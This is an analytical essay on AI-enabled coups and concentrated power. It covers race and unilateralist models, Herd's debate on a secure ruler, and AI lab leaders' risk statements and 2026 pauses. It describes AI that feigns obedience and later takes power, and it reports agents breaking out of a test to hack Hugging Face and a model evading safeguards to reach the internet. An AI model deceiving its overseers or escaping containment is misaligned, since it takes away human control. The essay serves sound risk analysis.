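Forethought argues that coups are a danger whether or not developers solve alignment. If Reeves intends to rule the country, a perfectly aligned system will help him. If developers wrongly believe they have solved alignment, a leader may attempt a coup with AI that only pretends to obey. That leader might hold power for a while, until the AI takes it. The danger is smaller if the AI is obviously unreliable, because few people would attempt a coup with AI they knew they could not trust.

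80,000 Hours also thinks fear of misaligned AI could discourage people from trying to seize power. Progress on alignment would remove that fear, so it could make coups more likely even as it reduces the risk of extinction. That is a poor reason to stop alignment research, but it means developers also have to decide whom the system will obey and which orders it will refuse.

### How long a small group could rule

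Concentrated power has led to some of history's worst atrocities. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population between 1975 and 1979, when a Vietnamese invasion ended their rule. A group that controlled the whole world would have no neighbours to invade it. Forethought thinks a coup in the country with the best AI could eventually lead to such control.

Dictators grow old, lose the support of their allies and die. AI could remove these limits too. A ruler could replace even the people who helped him take power with AI, and 80,000 Hours suggests that AI systems could go on enforcing his values after his death. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if the economy and the army no longer needed people.

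80,000 Hours takes seriously the arguments that rule by a few might turn out better than this, but does not find them very convincing. One argument is that a ruler who was certain to keep power would have less reason to torture dissidents, but 80,000 Hours replies that he could still be cruel out of spite or ideology. Another is that AI could make everyone rich, but the wealth might not reach everyone. In her interview, Hadshar points out that rich countries already let people in poor countries starve when preventing it would cost them very little. Even a generous ruler could make the moral errors of his own time permanent, since nobody could correct him.

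### Estimates of the probability

Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high", and 80,000 Hours considers it high enough to be very concerning, but neither gives a percentage. The guesses in the 2025 letter to heads of AI laboratories add up to a 10% chance of a permanent world dictator by 2030.

Other forecasts concern developments that would make a coup easier. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers in aggregate gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but they gave the same chance of all human jobs being automated only by 2116. They may expect a long delay between building such machines and using them everywhere, or the wording of the question may have changed their answers. In 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous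 lethal weapon system by 2030.

Nobody can combine these figures into the probability of a coup. One autonomous weapon would not make a coup possible, and a group that relied on hacking or political strategy might not need its own army.

### Objections to the argument

#### Rivals and governments would resist

Coups are very rare in mature democracies. Politicians, generals, judges and rival companies all have power to lose, and they would fight to keep it. Forethought sees this resistance as a reason for hope, because no powerful person can be sure of winning, so nearly all of them should want to prevent a coup.

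But people who share an interest in stopping a plot may not act together, as Singh's work on coups shows. They may not recognise the danger until the plotter is too strong, and a leader who already commands the army or the civil service can use the institutions that should have resisted him. Measures that restrain one group can also help another take power. Closer government supervision of AI companies would make it harder for an executive to seize power but might make it easier for a president.

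The timing of automation therefore matters a great deal. A plotter who tries to seize power while the country still depends on human workers may fail as Ghana's military government did, but waiting until machines can replace those workers gives everyone else more time to notice and respond.

#### AI may spread too quickly

If several companies have equally good AI and sell it to everyone, no leader will have exclusive access. 80,000 Hours accepts that this could happen if AI speeds up its own development only a little, or if competition forces companies to release their best models.

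This objection is strongest against scenarios in which one company gets far ahead of everyone else. It is much weaker against scenarios in which a head of state has robots that obey him, because he can buy them from several competing companies. Forethought agrees that a single leading project would greatly increase the danger, but thinks a serious risk would remain with several. Equal access to a model also doesn't give everyone equal power. At the same price per copy, a company that spends $1 billion running a model gets a million times as many copies as a person who spends $1,000.

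#### The plotter might lose control

A plotter who hands an army or a government to AI may find that the AI has goals of its own. That risk should deter a sensible person, and it might have deterred Reeves.

The risk of an AI takeover would not deter someone planning a coup who wrongly believed that the AI was loyal. As with the launch of a superintelligence, the person most likely to act is the one who most underestimates the danger. Mistakes would also be harder to catch, because most people would oppose the coup and the plotter could not ask many of them to supervise the AI. The result could be a human coup followed by an AI takeover.

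#### Coups could distract from misaligned AI

Some people who consider misaligned AI the greater danger worry that work on preventing coups will take attention away from that danger, or even make it worse. In one hypothetical case, an AI takeover would destroy all the value of humanity's future and a human coup only a tenth of it, but the coup would prevent an AI takeover by ending the race to build more powerful AI. If stopping the coup left a 20% chance of an AI takeover, it would raise the expected loss from 10% to 20% and so do more harm than good.

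The assumption that a coup would prevent an AI takeover is doubtful. A coup in one country might leave the international race as intense as before, and the attempt would give misaligned AI an excellent opportunity to take power for itself. If the AI instead handed power to the plotter, that would suggest alignment had gone fairly well, so an AI takeover might have been unlikely even without the coup.

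Much of the practical work also reduces both dangers. An audit that can find a model's loyalty to a chief executive may also find a goal nobody intended, and better security makes it harder for a person or an AI system to tamper with a model. Other measures could involve a trade-off. 80,000 Hours says it is unclear whether concentrated power would reduce or increase the other risks from AI overall.

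Publicizing the risk could give ambitious people ideas, or persuade them that they must seize power before somebody else does. 80,000 Hours therefore advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly. It considers research on audits and transparency safer than detailed accounts of how a takeover could work, because such research would be less useful to a plotter. By that standard, the Reeves scenario is riskier to publish than its accompanying recommendations, although officials who had never read such a scenario might not see why they needed the recommendations.

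## The view that concentrated control can be the safer course

If many developers had powerful AI, it would be harder for any one of them to seize power, but each of them could launch a system that kills everyone. People who favour concentrated control fear such a launch more than a seizure of power. They usually argue that fewer developers would make fewer fatal mistakes and have less reason to hurry. One recent essay goes further, arguing that a person with complete, secure power over a superintelligence would probably use it well.

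### Honest mistakes

Suppose ten projects are each run by people who care only about the common good, and each can launch a superintelligence without anyone's permission. The system is in fact too dangerous for even one project to launch. Each project assesses it independently and has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one launches.

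Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem. If N people can each take an action alone, and each has a probability p of wrongly thinking it worthwhile, the chance that somebody takes it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p at 5%, that is about 10% for two projects, 23% for five and 64% for twenty.

In the model of the unilateralist's curse, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too low as too high. Nobody is selfish or biased, but the most optimistic person decides for everyone. The chance that somebody acts rises quickly with the number of people, even when the action is clearly bad. If its true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error (roughly the size of a typical error), one person has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for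 a good action, and among four people the chance that somebody acts is about 50%. The winner's curse works the same way, but it harms bidders who want something for themselves, while the unilateralist's curse also affects altruists.

One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

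#### Ways to lift the curse

Putting one person in charge would reduce the chance of a mistaken launch. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even an arbitrary rule for choosing that person would work, such as letting the tallest member of the group decide while everyone else complies. With ten projects, the chance would fall from 40% to 5%.

A majority vote would do much better. If the projects' errors are independent, the chance that six or more of the ten make the same mistake is about three in a million. Real projects share tests and assumptions, so the true figure would be far higher, as it was for the three reviewers with a common blind spot. But ten projects that obey a vote can decide together whether to launch without any one controlling the others. The curse is a good argument for deciding jointly, but a much weaker one for giving all the power to one project.

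Projects that cannot communicate could each be more cautious instead. Before launching, a leader would ask how far to trust her favourable estimate if everyone else has considered the same question and decided against it. In one version of the model, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, but each of four people should act only if her estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

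Deciding who gets a vote is harder. People who concluded years ago that superintelligence was too dangerous to build will not have a system to launch, so a vote among those who do would leave out many of the sceptics. But giving every project a veto would block many safe systems, as requiring all three reviewers to agree did.

Bostrom and colleagues also admit that acting alone has sometimes turned out well. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most others with access to them presumably opposed a leak. A researcher who exposed a dangerous secret at an AI company would also be acting alone. A norm of deferring to colleagues, which could prevent a rash launch, could therefore also protect a cover-up.

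Having only one project would also help much less if that project kept reassessing a dangerous system until the system passed, like the company that resubmitted one to its reviewers.

### Racing with fewer precautions

Competition gives developers a reason to knowingly take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins and precautions slow a team down.

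Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Its system then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, capability mostly decides who wins, and a team gains little by choosing a lower level of safety.

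A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. The team does not care which team succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The model assumes that every team chooses the level of safety that is best for it, given what the others choose. The simplest case has n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins, its system is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The team stops cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal:

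s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

If µ is 2 and e is 1, two teams both choose complete safety, but five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, which makes the risk of disaster 60%.

The next table applies the paper's formulas with µ set at 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
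| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. To the researchers' surprise, it also rises when teams know one another's capabilities, because the leading team can then be only as careful as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, since any more caution would make it worthwhile for the second team to overtake it by taking even greater risks. This finding complicates the case for companies being open about their progress, though the researchers note that secrecy can also make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

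Fewer teams are usually safer, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. The one exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ (the importance of skill) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk of disaster is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five.

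By the same logic, a single team would have nobody to beat and so no reason to take any risk. This result depends on the model's assumptions that any team can make its system completely safe by going slowly, and that no team is mistaken about how safe its system is. A launch also counts as a success in the model if the system obeys its makers, even if they then use it to rule everyone else. The model therefore can't show that a single team would be safer overall.

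Later models show other ways a race can go wrong. In *To regulate or not* (2019), some teams always skip precautions, and a race with more teams is more likely to include one of them, which then wins. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has only two firms, each of which can change its speed at any time, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Under certain conditions, including one on how much the firms discount the future, they race for ever, even if safety research advances almost as fast as they can develop the technology. Merging ten projects into two might therefore do very little to prevent a dangerous race.

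Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether racing is in a competitor's interest. They argue that haste also increases the danger to the racer, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they appear, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right, rivals could slow down without merging, but only if they recognised that slowing down was in their interest.

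### Herd's case for a secure ruler

Having fewer launchers would be little comfort if whoever was left in control oppressed everyone else. Seth Herd, in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, argues that this is less likely than most people assume. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He wrote the essay while debating a LessWrong user called cousin_it. They exchanged about ten rounds of drafts in private, and their final statements appear together in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*

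Herd thinks the first superintelligences will probably follow the instructions of a few people instead of acting on moral values of their own. If so, we may have to choose whether a few people or many hold this power.

Herd blames much of the cruelty of past rulers on their circumstances. They had to compete for power, and a ruler who lost it might be tortured or killed along with his family. They also wanted other people's labour and land, as when King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congolese for rubber. And their advisers misled them. Herd gives the example of a Soviet official who promised Khrushchev that his region would triple its meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that production suffered for years. He thinks that under dictatorships, famines caused by mismanagement have killed at least ten times as many people as malice has, though he says this depends on how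 one counts deaths that rulers foresaw and accepted.

By contrast, nobody could overthrow a ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals. He would not need anyone's labour, and he could get an honest answer to any question. He could make everyone else rich while giving up almost nothing himself. Herd believes that most people wish others more good than harm, so even a slightly well-meaning ruler would probably be generous.

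Herd also expects such a ruler to improve. People change a great deal over time, and he thinks they change for the better when they feel safe and hear honest criticism. He concludes that over decades or centuries, "secure power probably purifies" someone who started out mildly well-meaning.

If several rivals had superintelligence, they would not feel safe. Each might strike first for fear of what the others were building, and the most vicious might win. If most people had such systems, somebody would eventually use one to make a terrible weapon, and defenders would have to counter every weapon anyone invented. Herd doubts they could do this without constant surveillance of factories and computers everywhere, which would itself concentrate power in whoever ran it.

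If one powerful person controls a superintelligence for as long as they like, he estimates a 90% to 99% chance of a good or very good outcome and a 1% to 10% chance of a horrible one. He acknowledges that these are guesses, and nobody has ever held power this secure. He also admits that everything he knows about Russian serfdom, one of his main examples, came from asking AI models.

Herd does not want anyone to rule the world. He would prefer developers to wait until they have better plans, and he thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person. He says he would be undecided about whether few or many people should hold control if he were not worried that each additional developer might create a misaligned superintelligence. His conclusion therefore depends partly on this risk and partly on his hopes for human nature.

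### Replies to Herd

One reader said the evidence amounted to "wishful thinking" and compared the essay to a claim that real dictatorship has never been tried. The reader argued that decent people do not hurt others even when they could profit from it, so rulers who hurt others for a small gain were not decent. Herd answered that most powerful people have more empathy than sadism, and that profit would no longer matter to a ruler whose AI could produce anything. That would remove the profit motive for cruelty, but not the spite and ideology that 80,000 Hours worries about.

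Another reader doubted that comfort improves anyone, and imagined giving the same power to a three-year-old who would never face a difficulty unless they asked for one. People often reconsider their lives because something has gone wrong, and a superintelligence could supply endless distractions instead. Herd replied that he did not expect anyone's values to change, but thought an average person's existing values would do a lot of good if a superintelligence acted on them. But this reply gives up much of the essay's argument that a ruler's initial values probably won't determine the long-term outcome. If people's values do not improve, the outcome depends on who gets the power, and Herd accepts that sociopaths are overrepresented among the powerful.

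A third reader pointed out that many people are already physically safe and still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might control what people read and say to stay admired. Herd called this a good point. He thought the easiest way to win approval would be to give people what they want, but conceded that a ruler could instead have the AI make everyone think highly of him.

The debate with cousin_it was mostly about history and weapons. Leopold II treated Belgians well while he brutalised the Congolese, which cousin_it takes as evidence that abuse depends mainly on how much more power a ruler has than his subjects. A ruler who does not need his subjects' labour has less reason to exploit them, but also less reason to keep them alive. The early United States, for example, did not need the labour of Native Americans and so had less reason to keep them alive. And cousin_it expects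 rulers to choose an AI that flatters them over one that tells them the truth.

cousin_it argues that defences will improve along with weapons, so if someone makes a virus in a basement, an AI in another basement may find a cure. A commenter objected that this is a bet on defence beating every weapon that individuals or small groups could ever build, since a single failure could be fatal. In reply, cousin_it could not rule out such a failure but thought oppression by an all-powerful ruler was much more certain.

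They also disagreed about whether rivals would share their wealth. Herd thinks that after a brief period of competition, even 1% of what AI could produce would make everyone richer than they have ever been. But cousin_it thinks competition can consume any amount of wealth, and that the rulers who spend the least on ordinary people are the most likely to win. This argument is a reason to fear a handful of rival rulers, but it does not show that a single ruler would be worse. If anything, it supports Herd on that narrower question.

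Another objection applies even to a kind ruler. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a gentle master is still not free, because the master could change his mind. Everyone would be in the slave's position relative to the person who controlled the only superintelligence. Depending on others may also help keep people decent, since someone who needs colleagues, customers or voters has to consider what they want. If so, the security that Herd expects to improve a ruler would also remove a reason for him to behave well.

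Afterwards, Herd concluded that he and cousin_it had mostly been warning against different dangers. Herd did not want everyone to have AI capable of taking over the world, cousin_it did not want an elite to control such AI, and each would prefer to avoid both outcomes.

### One Western project or several

Governments may face a less extreme version of this choice. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The United States could in principle merge its leading projects into one, and Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project* (2024) examines what would change if it did.

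#### Racing

A single project would have no Western rivals, so it would have one less reason to rush. The benefit may be modest, because teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also encourage safety, because companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

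The effect on China is harder to predict. The United States might lengthen its lead by pooling its computing power, then use the extra time to pause before building superintelligence. But a merged project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause.

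Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, a single American project meant to win such a race could help to start it. One reason is that a country has a strong incentive to hurry if it believes the first to build superintelligence could dominate the world, however few competitors there are.

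#### Security

Criminals and foreign governments could do great harm by stealing a powerful model. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend than several projects would, and more help from the government, so stealing from it would probably be harder. But it would be a more tempting target, and serious attacks might begin earlier, before its defences were ready. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined. Forethought thinks the government could instead provide strong security for several projects, or require them to have it, though it acknowledges that its researchers are not security experts.

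#### Abuse of power

Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, which would make secret loyalties easier to hide. The project could keep its best systems to itself, because it would not need to sell them to compete. It would probably also work more closely with the president, leaving fewer people able to resist if the project or the president tried to seize power.

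A government could write rules to prevent this. The rules might limit the project's political activity, require its risk assessments to be published, and let many companies adapt and sell its models. But a single project would follow such rules only as long as somebody enforced them, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive. Forethought had seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its restrictions.

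#### A tentative conclusion

Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, because it might greatly increase the risk of a coup while doing little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Forethought stresses how uncertain this guess is. The guess could be wrong if regulators failed to restrain competing companies, if only a single project could keep its models secure, or if China proved unable to keep up. It also depends on the Forethought researchers' view that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%, which they recognise is lower than many others' estimates.

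They think the quality of the arrangements matters more than the number of projects. A central project could train and test models but be required to share them with many private companies. Alternatively, several projects could stay independent but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. The second design would greatly reduce the unilateralist's curse, since no company could decide alone to train such a system, and the body granting approval would not own the AI.

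### Many launchers or one unchecked holder

A rough calculation can compare the two dangers, using the earlier assumption that each independent project has a 5% chance of launching a system that kills everyone. The other assumptions are that a sole project that avoids this mistake might abuse its power, that the abuse would be as bad as extinction, and that several projects would prevent one another from abusing theirs.

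| Chance that a sole holder abuses its power | Total chance of catastrophe with one holder | Number of independent launchers with the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | Between one and two |
| 10% | 14.5% | About three |
| 30% | 33.5% | About eight |
| 50% | 52.5% | Between 14 and 15 |

If the chance of abuse is 10%, the top of Herd's range, one holder is about as dangerous as three launchers and far less dangerous than ten. If the chance is 50%, even ten launchers are safer than one holder. If racing made each launcher more careless, fewer would be enough to justify concentration. Regulation that made them careful would raise the number needed.

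Herd and Forethought could accept all of this arithmetic and still disagree about whether many people with powerful AI are more dangerous than one holder whom nobody can check. Herd thinks that if many people had AI able to invent weapons or build better AI, stopping them all from misusing it would require constant surveillance. He also thinks that most people now in positions of power would use sole control of a superintelligence well. Forethought expects that governments could restrain a few competing companies, but doubts that anyone could restrain a single project once it had become powerful enough.

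## What the leaders say and do about the risk

Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg have all talked in public about the dangers of AI, but they knew that regulators, investors and possible recruits were listening. Actions that require a leader or his company to sacrifice something are better evidence, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic put off valuable work.

### How likely they think a catastrophe is

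Musk said in February 2025 that there was a 20% chance of human "annihilation" by AI, according to Pillay. The leader in the earlier worked example would accept that risk only if a rival would probably launch anyway, and Musk gave a similar reason for joining the race.

In a 2023 interview quoted by Yudkowsky and Soares, Amodei put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. That could include disasters that most people survive, as well as extinction. In September 2025 he told an Axios conference that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In a January 2026 essay reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023.

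Amodei sounded more hopeful in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and said that the right choices could make the risks "very small". This is compatible with his earlier figures if he doubts that everyone will make the right choices. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks it would probably also take an international agreement.

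Altman has been less specific. In 2015, before co-founding OpenAI, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He also joked that AI would most likely end the world, but "in the meantime, there will be great companies". When he addressed Congress in May 2023, he listed privacy, disinformation, cybersecurity and other concerns, but not extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares cite this omission in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* as an example of executives saying different things to different audiences. But Altman also told the senators that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". Two weeks later he, Amodei and Hassabis signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

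Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that he had no figure for the risk, because giving one would imply a precision that nobody has. He said the risk was definitely not zero and probably not negligible.

Zuckerberg has sounded the least worried of the five. In 2017 he called talk of doomsday "pretty irresponsible", although in a July 2025 public letter he accepted that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. He has said more about who controls AI. Pillay quotes him as saying in January 2025 that AI is "only God if only one company or government controls it", and that the best way to keep it from getting out of control is to distribute it fairly equally.

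Altman gave his warning before he had an AI company to promote, and Amodei was working on AI safety in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. These dates are evidence against some critics' view that the leaders warn about the end of the world to advertise how powerful their products are. But Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that even in 2015, calling AI a threat to the world could help a talented executive raise tens of millions of dollars from funders who took the threat seriously.

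### Why they build anyway

Amodei began his career as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research. He wants to keep ahead of authoritarian countries, and he also hopes that Anthropic can start a "race to the top" by showing that careful development is profitable, so that its rivals copy Anthropic. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practices.

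Amodei admits that this strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz's main objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* is that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Mowshowitz also thinks even Anthropic's own safety standard is far too low.

Altman and Brockman consider it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI. They cite scientific discovery, new treatments and national security in OpenAI's November 2026 proposal, and say competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Hassabis has long described his plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else.

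Leaders often express fear of a particular rival, but the rival changes. Emails among OpenAI's founders show that they worried about Google. Yudkowsky and Soares note that AI researchers now often mention China, which was not the reason people gave when OpenAI began. Leaders may have been responding to changes in the competition, but if there is always some rival to fear, nobody can observe what they would do without one.

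### Disease and longer life

Several leaders talk about curing disease and spend money on living longer, as one would expect if mortality is a reason to hurry.

Amodei has given the most personal account. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that he felt the urgency himself. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he suggested that AI-driven biology might double the human lifespan to about 150 years. But *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which begins with the story of his father's death, argued for slower AI development, so he was evidently willing to accept some delay despite the urgency he felt.

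Hassabis founded a drug-design company, Isomorphic Labs, inside Google's parent company in 2021. In April 2025 he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help end disease within about a decade. When Altman announced a data-centre project at the White House in January 2025, he predicted that AI would cure diseases "at an unprecedented rate".

Altman has also made the best-documented investment in longevity. Antonio Regalado reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that Altman had put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which aims to add ten years to healthy human life. In 2018 Regalado reported that Altman was one of 25 people who had paid a refundable $10,000 deposit to join the waiting list of Nectome, a brain-preservation company.

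These payments suggest that Altman would like to live longer, or at least finds the research exciting and potentially profitable. They do not show that he would accept a higher launch risk in order to live longer. He put about twice as much, $375 million, into a nuclear fusion company. An investor who expected superintelligence to cure ageing soon would also have less need for a separate longevity company. If Retro succeeded, Altman would have less reason to hurry the launch.

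Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged $3 billion in 2016 towards curing, preventing or managing all disease by the end of the century. He would be 115 by then, so the pledge is poor evidence that he is trying to save his own life. Musk said in a March 2022 interview that people should not try to live for a very long time, because most never change their minds and society would stagnate. He added that he was not afraid of dying. If he meant what he said, neither the shared-danger argument nor the argument for haste applies well to him.

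### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused training of its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* In September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, as Avery Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI said the September delay had a "real competitive cost", in a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

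Almost any motive except competition could explain these pauses. A company that carries on after a serious breach invites lawsuits, loses customers and gives legislators a reason to act. A leader who feared for his own life, or for everyone's, would stop too. Competition favours carrying on, so the pauses show that some other motive outweighed it for a few weeks, but not which one.

Altman also seems willing to delay a large financial gain for OpenAI's investors. OpenAI filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, but he has signalled that it will not go ahead while safety risks are mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). His motive could be public duty or a wish to avoid selling shares just after a series of accidents. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI.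 If that was still true, the delay cost him less than it cost his colleagues, and wealth is a weak explanation for his decisions at OpenAI. Power and reputation could still matter to him a great deal.

### The call for a slower pace

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He said he had changed his mind about the speed of AI development because, since about the summer, AI had become much better at helping to build its successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents might do. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

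He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal.

Amodei thought even "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers could learn a lot from studying current models. A pause of that length is close to the optimal 1.3 years in Bostrom's model when safety progress is fast at first, so it would suit someone impatient for new medicines. It would also suit someone who wants to stay ahead of China, another of Amodei's stated aims, so we can't tell from the length he chose which consideration mattered more to him.

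The leaders of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Ben Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks and would also admit independent evaluators. Hassabis also agreed with the call to slow down. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk wrote "Dario is right" but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. Zuckerberg was not one of the four, and his view that safety comes from distributing AI widely is hard to reconcile with limits set by a few leading companies.

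In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on their most powerful AI systems for six months. He incorporated xAI the same month. He may have wanted a pause but prepared for not getting one, or he may have wanted time for xAI to catch up.

AI leaders risk very little by agreeing with a rival in public, and a slowdown could even be profitable. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a serious accident at any leading AI company could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to want its rivals to be careful. Each new generation of models also costs much more than the last, so the journalist Reed Albergotti argues that a slower race would make it easier for the laboratories to show investors a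 path to profit. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagrees with the call to slow down. He may be right, but he also has a business interest in opposing a slowdown.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic since 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok is sceptical. He argues that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas AI regulation is now debated in public, which tends to weaken business influence.

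Companies' private lobbying is better evidence than their leaders' online posts. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, as Axios reported. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of the company's main lobbyists promised to revise the bill's provisions on whether federal rules would override state laws. The following month, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. Someone concerned mainly with avoiding liability would probably have asked for that protection.

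AI company employees have also called for a slower pace, in an open letter that Amodei's essay links to, *Pacing the Frontier*. Ordinary employees get less public credit for such a letter than a chief executive does, and they may annoy their employers, so concern for reputation explains it less well. Fear for their own lives and concern for other people's could both explain it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. He was supporting his colleague Jacob Coxon, who had resigned because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Preventing such a disaster would save both men along with everyone else, so the two motives can't be told apart even if the men are sincere. Employees who own shares could also benefit if a slowdown made the industry more profitable.

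### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of developing its next leading model, from November until at least January. He said no accident or credible fear of one had prompted the decision. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller experiments continued, which would make up for some of the lost time, and that Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was dissatisfied with progress by January.

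No incident forced Anthropic to act, so this is better evidence of caution than OpenAI's pauses. It also went beyond what the company had led investors to expect. Mowshowitz had read its prospectus to mean that Anthropic would admit evaluators but otherwise would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

But the cost may have been small. Anthropic's shares had begun trading eleven days before the announcement, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, so the news could not reduce the proceeds. The share price rose 16%, to $106.45, on the day of the announcement. If Amodei still held about 245 million shares, they gained roughly $3.6 billion. The delay may not have caused the rise, because a broker also recommended the shares that day and UA.News reports that they joined a major stock index.

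Six weeks is also short for a company that had devoted little of its computing power to safety. Anthropic said that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That figure does not count staff time, and some safety research needs little computing power.

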